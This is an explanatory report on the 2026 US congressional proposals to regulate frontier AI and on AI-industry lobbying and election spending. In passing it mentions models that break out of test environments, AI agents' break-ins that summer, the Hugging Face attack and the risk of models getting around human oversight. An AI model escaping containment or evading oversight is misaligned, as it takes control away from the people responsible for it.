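Lawmakers proposed at least six laws on frontier AI in 2026, and Congress had passed none of them by 6 December. The main proposal in June relied on published safety plans and private audits, and would have overridden some state laws for three years. The leading bills in December would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market and would leave stronger state laws in place.

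### The proposals of the spring

In March, the White House published legislative recommendations asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a light national standard. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes the approach as more nuanced than blanket preemption, however. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

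Some senators wanted much more. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to create an evaluation program for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model or face fines of at least $1 million a day. A Senate Republican bill that Biometric Update covered alongside the White House's recommendations also included an Energy Department program, to study risks such as loss of control over AI systems.

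The first detailed compromise came from the House. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that lawmakers publish for comment before introducing a bill. In a joint Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they welcomed Trump's voluntary reviews but presented a national law as the next step.

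Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and Trahan wanted more oversight of AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Trahan accepted some preemption of state laws, and Obernolte accepted federal duties that the moratorium had lacked.

The draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also cover the security of model weights, the response to serious incidents, and dangers from a company's own use of its models, including the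 risk that a model gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, would check some of this work. The draft would also write the Commerce Department's testing center into law and have it develop voluntary guidelines and standards, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*).

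In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Development and use are hard to separate, because a state law about what a chatbot may tell a child governs its use but may force the developer to train it differently. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on labeling AI content. It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that similar duties would move into federal law and state attorneys general could enforce them. But Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

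Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Ted Lieu, the vice chair of the House Democratic caucus, said the draft left out too many issues and promised that the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year (860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*).

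### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill on 23 July with two other members from each party. The FRONTIER Act kept only the parts of the draft that concern Commerce. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's law, and the government could change the threshold by rule. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes a tiered system in which a company's duties grow with its size:

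- Large developers would publish a safety framework, follow it, and report safety incidents to the government. State attorneys general could ask to receive the incident reports too.
- The very largest would also have to hire a licensed auditor to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, puts the cutoff at $5 billion in revenue.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and license the auditors.

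The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

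One clause in this part of the bill would restrain the government as well as the companies, by making the emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the clause had been law in June, Commerce would probably have had to offer Anthropic a hearing over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and tell Congress about the order. Officials could still try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as foreigners' access to American technology.

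The new version also narrowed preemption. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI, mainly new requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Other state AI laws would be largely unaffected.

The FRONTIER Act won over several of the draft's critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, which had said that Congress should not pass the June draft, called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The quotation comes from *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise compiled by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and the collection is not a fair sample of opinion. Even in that collection, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, warned that states should not lose their laws before the federal replacements were ready.

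That warning looks reasonable, because the bill depends on an office that does not exist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions section creates the under secretary's position. The under secretary would have 180 days to write all the required rules. Commerce's existing testing center had no permanent director for months in 2026, and the department was months late with guidance on broadband funding. If the new office were equally slow, developers might go for some time without new state rules or working federal ones.

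Lieu introduced a narrower bipartisan bill around the same time. It would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would have little effect on copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

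### The Senate negotiations

Three senators worked on a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not published the text by mid-September, but Reuters learned the main terms from Senate aides and others close to the talks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

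The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer that published every document the FRONTIER Act requires might still breach this duty if it ignored a danger it should have noticed. Because a duty of care doesn't list required steps, it is less likely to go out of date than a rule that does. But a company may not find out what the duty requires until a court or regulator decides that it did too little.

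The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how strong this power should be and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

Cruz described the draft's subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final text were limited to those risks, it might not cover the break-ins by AI agents that summer, which were why many lawmakers wanted a bill. The draft would also override state AI laws.

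### The draft that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own confidential bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The text surprised some of the company's usual allies because Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 and publicly supported a federal power to block dangerous models. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, The Next Web reported.

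One difference was that Anthropic's draft would not require auditors to have a license. The FRONTIER Act's licensing system is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditors, and the bill also has rules on conflicts of interest. However, few organizations can evaluate a frontier model well, and a slow licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire.

The two proposals also differed in who has to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary issues an order first and defends it afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the risk of catastrophe was imminent. That would protect a company from officials who dislike it, which Anthropic had good reason to want after its dispute with the Pentagon. It would also make it harder for the government to act in an emergency, because proof that a danger is imminent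 may come only shortly before the harm.

The draft would have overridden some state laws as well. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### The bills after the election

Four Democrats and a Republican put forward stronger proposals after the November midterms. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day (announcement carried by Targeted News Service). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, followed with the MONITOR Act.

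*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares the three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Could the government stop a model? | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private auditors, for the largest developers | Yes, by emergency order | Bars new state duties on catastrophic risk |
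| Senate negotiators' draft, September | In dispute | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Private evaluators without a license | Only by proving imminent catastrophic risk in court | Overrides some state laws |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Independent verification organizations | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Leaves stronger laws in place |
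| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes, since every release needs approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of these bills that would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trump's June order expressly ruled out such a system. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the bill close to what the administration already does informally, as when OpenAI waited for officials to finish with GPT-5.6. Under a statute, developers would at least know in advance which models need approval.

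The updated FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would mostly be judged against its own framework. A cautious company that promised a lot could face more legal trouble than a careless one that promised little, unless the minimum requirements were strict.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before public release. Models would have to meet government standards. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack.

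The same bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would fill a gap in the main federal hacking statute, which generally requires intent. Such liability gives developers a financial reason to contain their agents, even without inspections. It works less well for disasters that cause more damage than the company could pay for.

Its most unusual section is about the pace of development. The Commerce testing center could require companies to set and stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. The section addresses the worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress becomes too fast for anyone to check. Hashim and colleagues read the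 section as allowing the center to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

Those would be large powers for a center that had about $10 million to spend in 2026. Embedding evaluators in half a dozen companies would require far more people with rare skills, and a weak evaluator who depends on the company for explanations may be worse than a competent private auditor. The other two bills presumably rely on private verifiers partly for this reason. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. Private auditing would reduce the government's need for experts, but officials would still have to tell good verifiers from bad ones.

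Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into effect, apart from the power to issue emergency orders. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, its safety standards would not be binding until the autumn of 2028.

The penalties are hard to compare because they punish different things. The June draft set fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would consume most of its revenue. A developer with $5 billion would lose only about 7% and might prefer to pay the fine for a few weeks while it finished a release. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day is for defying an emergency order, and the threat of prosecution for doing so would probably worry executives more than the fine.

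### How a bill dies

Most bills die because nobody schedules a vote on them. A new bill goes to one or more committees, and each committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the agenda. In the House, 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, but members of the majority are usually reluctant to defy their own leaders.

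The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither has a leadership role there, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted. One of their cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed in August for a September markup (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The bill had still not advanced when Trahan rewrote it in November.

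Bills also face an obstacle in the Senate, where any senator can prolong debate and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026, so even a bill they all supported would have needed seven other votes. Cruz therefore needed an agreement with Klobuchar, and a bill that only preempted state laws had little chance.

Senators can avoid these delays by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill immediately, and it passes without a recorded vote unless another senator objects. The Senate handles many uncontroversial matters this way. Sponsors sometimes make the request knowing it will fail, because the objector then has to oppose the bill in public.

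Any bill not enacted by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and start from the beginning.

### Cruz's objection on 29 September

Cruz had planned a markup on AI before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By mid-September, the chance of passing anything before the midterms was almost gone, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

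On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," said Cruz, who was frustrated and said any markup would have to wait for the post-election session (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The same day, supporters of a different bill tried to pass it by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to new models. Cruz objected, which blocked its passage.

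His comments that morning suggest one reason for his objection. He was leading negotiations on a bill that would override state laws, and if the Senate had passed a safety bill that left those laws in place, he would have had less to offer Democrats in exchange for overriding them. There is also a reasonable procedural case for objecting. A board with early access to every leading company's unreleased models would need rules on security and conflicts of interest, and senators cannot amend a bill that passes by unanimous consent unless everyone agrees to the changes.

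The objection left the Senate without a bill to pass, however, because Cruz's own bill was not ready. A few hours later, Trump and six companies had a voluntary accord to show voters, while Congress had still not passed a law. Cruz was not solely responsible, since a bill that cleared the Senate that day would still have needed the approval of the House and the president. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

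### Who changed the texts

The clearest case of outside influence is the narrowing of preemption between June and July. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a bill with much narrower preemption. Trahan's office said feedback had led them to narrow it and sharpen the audits. The Institute for Law & AI had asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers, and the bill included both.

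Like the safety groups, House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft, and Trahan could hardly pass a bill that her own party's leaders rejected. The advertisements may have mattered mostly because they reinforced what her colleagues were already telling her.

The influence of unions is harder to assess. Labor groups opposed the June draft, which included workforce provisions, and the July bill dropped them. But the sponsors might have cut those provisions anyway, because they kept only the parts that concern Commerce, and a shorter bill has to get through fewer committees.

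State attorneys general had argued against preemption since 2025. The June draft would let them enforce the federal standards, and the July bill would let them receive incident reports. Sponsors may have added these provisions to reduce the officials' opposition, though no public evidence links either provision to a specific request.

Events probably shaped the bills as much as lobbying did. The Institute for Law & AI links Trahan's interest in a deal to the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. After the Hugging Face attack, Subramanyam asked for new language on containing models during tests. Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that "break out of test environments", and the bill's liability section appears to be a response to the same incidents.

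The SAFE AI Act also meets the main demands that the coalition including ARI had made to Senate leaders in September. The coalition wrote to the Senate and the bill came from the House, so the coalition and the bill's sponsors may have reached similar conclusions independently because they hold similar views.

There is less evidence that Anthropic's draft changed anything. The three bills of late 2026 all left stronger state laws in place, while the draft would have overridden some. A company can still influence a bill by supplying definitions and technical language that busy staff adopt, which is hard to detect from outside. The leak probably reduced Anthropic's influence for a while, since any office that used its wording would have had to explain why.

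The biggest change is that the main House bill no longer includes preemption, probably more because of the election than because of any lobby. Trahan had accepted preemption to get Republican support in a Republican Congress. After 3 November her party was about to control both chambers, so she could drop it. Doing so may have lost her Obernolte's support. He is not formally a sponsor of her new version, although she says they are still talking. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that not every Republican insists on preemption, but she was the only Republican on any of the three bills.

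### The post-election session and the next Congress

The session between the election and 3 January was Cruz's last chance to hold a markup as chairman. Hashim and colleagues did not include his bill among the three serious ones under consideration in early December, which suggests the talks had not recovered.

The annual defense bill was the most promising vehicle for frontier AI legislation because Congress has to pass it. But the three measures that cleared their last committee step on 3 December restrict chip exports and chipmaking machines and do not regulate how developers build or test models. A frontier bill would have been much harder to add than the chip bills, which had existed for months. Trahan had published only a summary of her new version in November, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

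A smaller provision of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would extend the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information through fiscal 2035. The Senate voted in August to extend the law only to 11 December 2026, so lawmakers may have to address it before they adjourn, whatever happens to the rest of the draft.

The administration is also acting without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If the companies comply, they will have less reason to oppose a law requiring audits, but senators who dislike regulation will have a stronger argument that no law is needed.

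In January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally succeed Cruz. The measures she and Mike Rounds requested in their autumn letters are closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the White House's recommendations. In the House, Trahan has argued that Democrats can't wait until the 2028 election to deliver the safeguards voters want. Lieu's commission, which had promised its framework by the end of 2026, may prefer its own text to Trahan's.

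New committee chairs can give these bills the hearings and markups they never had, but the bills will still need Republican votes. With 54 seats, Senate Democrats would be six votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. The Republicans who supply those votes may again ask for preemption of state law, and Democrats would then have to decide how much state law to give up in exchange for a federal power to block a dangerous model.

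## Lobbying and election money

Companies with a stake in these bills pay lobbyists to talk to lawmakers and officials. In 2026 their executives and investors also spent tens of millions of dollars to influence which lawmakers were elected. Some of this spending supported opposing goals, because AI companies disagree about how much regulation they want.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Meta reported $5.9 million for July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million. The half-year figures in the table come from the Financial Times, as reported by digi.no in *KI-gigantene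 pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Close to its 2024 rate |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
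| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined | July to September | About $7.5 million | Up 61% in a year |

The AI developers account for most of the growth. Anthropic reported $720,000 for all of 2024 and spent nearly five times that in half of 2026. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024. Meta spent about $24 million that year, roughly its current pace. The older companies already had large Washington offices, while the developers are still building theirs.

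The trend is more certain than the exact amounts. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, put the two developers' combined spending at $3.17 million in the second quarter and reported that Anthropic alone had passed Nvidia. But POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for all three companies that quarter, so Nvidia would have spent almost as much as the other two combined. The figures may differ because some counts add outside lobbying firms' reported fees to company totals that already include them.

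These sums also cover every subject a company lobbies on. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that eleven technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent about $20 million in the first quarter, but much of that presumably concerned social media, privacy and taxes. Nvidia also has its chip sales to China to defend. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend lobbying on frontier AI rules.

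Andreessen Horowitz also lobbies in Washington, though its founders have put their largest sums into elections. Anthropic now lobbies more than OpenAI does and supports some binding rules, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which wants more oversight, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the advocacy groups have much less money than the companies, and tax law limits how much some of them can lobby. A charity that chooses the standard spending test can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is.

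### What disclosure leaves out

A lobbying report gives the total spent and lists the bills, subjects and federal bodies involved. It omits whom the lobbyists met and what they asked for. If one company lobbied for the FRONTIER Act and another against it, both would list the bill, but their reports would not show which side each took.

People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client don't have to register, so these figures don't include a chief executive's calls to the president. They also usually exclude grants to think tanks and advertisements that urge voters to contact their representative, such as the ones Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against preemption in Massachusetts. Companies can choose between two definitions of lobbying, one of which includes work on state laws, so their totals are not strictly comparable.

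Disclosure of election spending also has gaps. A super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, must name its donors. But a nonprofit donor can usually keep its own sources secret, so campaigners call such funding "dark money". The Intercept also reported that the largest AI network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

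### The rival networks

AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). They were copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who support rules the industry opposes, and rewarding allies in both parties.

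The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a national law that overrides state ones. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the main donors. News reports put its starting fund at around $100 million, but that evidently included pledges, since The Texas Tribune (2026) found that it had raised a little more than $50 million by the end of 2025.

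Leading the Future has a super PAC for Democrats called Think Big, one for Republicans called American Mission, and a nonprofit called Build American AI. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics, calculated in July that Leading the Future's super PACs had raised $75.8 million and spent $24.7 million. Of that spending, 38% supported Republicans, 29% supported Democrats, 33% opposed Democrats and none opposed Republicans.

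Public First formed a few months later in direct response and calls for stronger safeguards. It also has an arm for each party, and Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs the Democratic one. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in early 2026 (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million.

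Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. The condition may have little effect, because a gift that pays for staff and policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action had also received $30 million from undisclosed sources by June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker.

The same tracker lists four committees funded by Meta. Forge the Future spent on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow spent on races in Illinois. The other two, with $45 million and $20 million, had not yet spent anything. The four committees had spent only $1.9 million by June. Their targets suggest that Meta was at least as worried about state legislatures as about Congress.

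### Alex Bores's primary

The most expensive fight was over New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is heavily Democratic, so whoever won the primary on 23 June 2026 was almost certain to replace the retiring Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future chose as its main target Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer who had co-written New York's RAISE Act.

By mid-June the network had spent more than $7 million on advertisements against Bores. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him, and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Bores warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

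Leading the Future ultimately spent about $8.1 million. Estimates of Public First's spending range from $13 million (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*) to about $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from all the groups that favored AI safety rules.

Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who led him by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Together with Leading the Future's spending, that brought the total against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, compared with up to $19 million for Bores.

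It is hard to say whether Leading the Future defeated Bores. The four-point margin was small, and $8 million buys a lot of advertising in one district, but Rogelberg notes that Lasher was expected to win. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports safety rules, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of victory (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Calvin was on Bores's side, so his account deserves some skepticism, but it is plausible because the attacks made Bores, an assemblyman, nationally known and brought him more money than the attackers spent.

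In any case, the result did little for Leading the Future's aims, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly meant to signal to other politicians that they can expect heavy spending against them if they lead on AI regulation without consulting the industry. Nobody can count the bills this threat has stopped, but several politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won. In Congress, the strongest frontier AI bills of the year came out five months after Bores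 lost. Lawmakers had also seen Public First spend more to defend an ally than Leading the Future had spent on the attack.

### The record in November

Both networks mostly backed winners in the primaries. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won by the summer and one had lost, while Public First had backed the winner in every race but Bores's.

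These records are weak evidence that the money decided races, because a group can get a high win rate by giving to candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this for Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Donations to safe candidates may still buy some goodwill.

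The AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then grew cautious. Five days before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He attributes their caution to public anger over data centers and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

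The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, and that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

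A bad year for Republicans explains much of this. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) found that 44% of the $3.2 billion that outside groups of all kinds spent on general election races backed winners. For the largest Republican spender in the table, the share was 3%. A Republican with AI money may therefore have lost because of the party label. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but crypto groups supplied about two-thirds of the money White counted, so the result is only weak evidence about AI money.

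The advertisements also make it hard to treat the election results as verdicts on AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) covers more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement for a Texas Republican called him a "MAGA warrior". A strategist for Leading the Future told Fox News that the group talks to its own supporters about the need for a "national regulatory framework on AI". Voters who saw only the partisan advertisements could hardly have endorsed or rejected that framework.

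### What voters want

Most Americans want more caution than Leading the Future does. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy nonprofit, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and a majority in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll also favored slowing development.

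The wording of such questions affects the answers. The Gallup question did not mention China, which is Trump's usual reason for avoiding new rules, and a senator can't tell from support for "rules" in general whether to license auditors or override California's law. But the answers are too lopsided for wording alone to explain.

AI was also a low priority for most voters, at least until the summer. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had gained importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Lawmakers could therefore vote against public opinion on AI without much fear of losing their seats over it.

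Data centers are different because they affect people's electricity bills and neighborhoods. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November. Those results are stronger evidence of what people care about than a poll, though someone who opposes a nearby data center may have no opinion on how the government should test frontier models.

### What the money buys

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) found that the side with more money won a lobbying fight only about half the time. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, then followed the resulting 98 issues for four years and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. About 60% of the issues ended with no change in policy. Wealthy groups often had wealthy opponents, and existing policy already reflected the outcome of earlier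 fights, so defending it was much easier than changing it.

That fits the two failed attempts at preemption in 2025, when the companies needed Congress to act. In the fight over federal safety rules, companies that oppose a bill have the advantage. The book's findings apply less well to presidential orders, and its cases date from 1999 to 2002, before super PACs existed.

Donations seem to help people get a meeting with a member of Congress or senior staff. In a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. These members had all given to campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that they were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff took part in 12.5% of cases when the office knew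 about the donations and 2.4% when it did not.

Which offices knew about the donations was random, so the donations very likely caused the difference. But the experiment measured who came to a meeting, not how anyone voted afterward. The effect may also be smaller for the heads of the largest AI companies, who can get a meeting without donating. It probably matters more for investors, smaller firms and advocacy groups. The experiment also did not test the threat that Leading the Future made in New York, which might make a lawmaker listen without any donation.

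Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) found that the views of people with middle incomes had almost no measurable effect on policy after accounting for the views of affluent Americans and organized interest groups. The study used 1,779 survey questions, asked from 1981 to 2002, about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. Changes that 80% of the public favored became policy only about 43% of the time.

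Critics have weakened the first finding considerably. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical model explained little of the variation in outcomes and tended to understate the influence of middle-income people. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time.

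The second finding is more useful for AI. A large majority for safety rules in a poll doesn't mean Congress will pass any, even if no company opposes them. The study's results on interest groups are harder to apply, because it scored each issue by the number of powerful groups for and against a change. On frontier AI, Anthropic and OpenAI's backers would partly cancel each other out in that score.

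Research on AI specifically suggests that lobbying and campaign spending are only part of the industry's influence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and three colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies shape regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten were worried about the industry's influence over academic research, and nine about its control of the information that reaches policymakers. These are the opinions of a small group, and the study did not test whether any policy would have been different without the companies.

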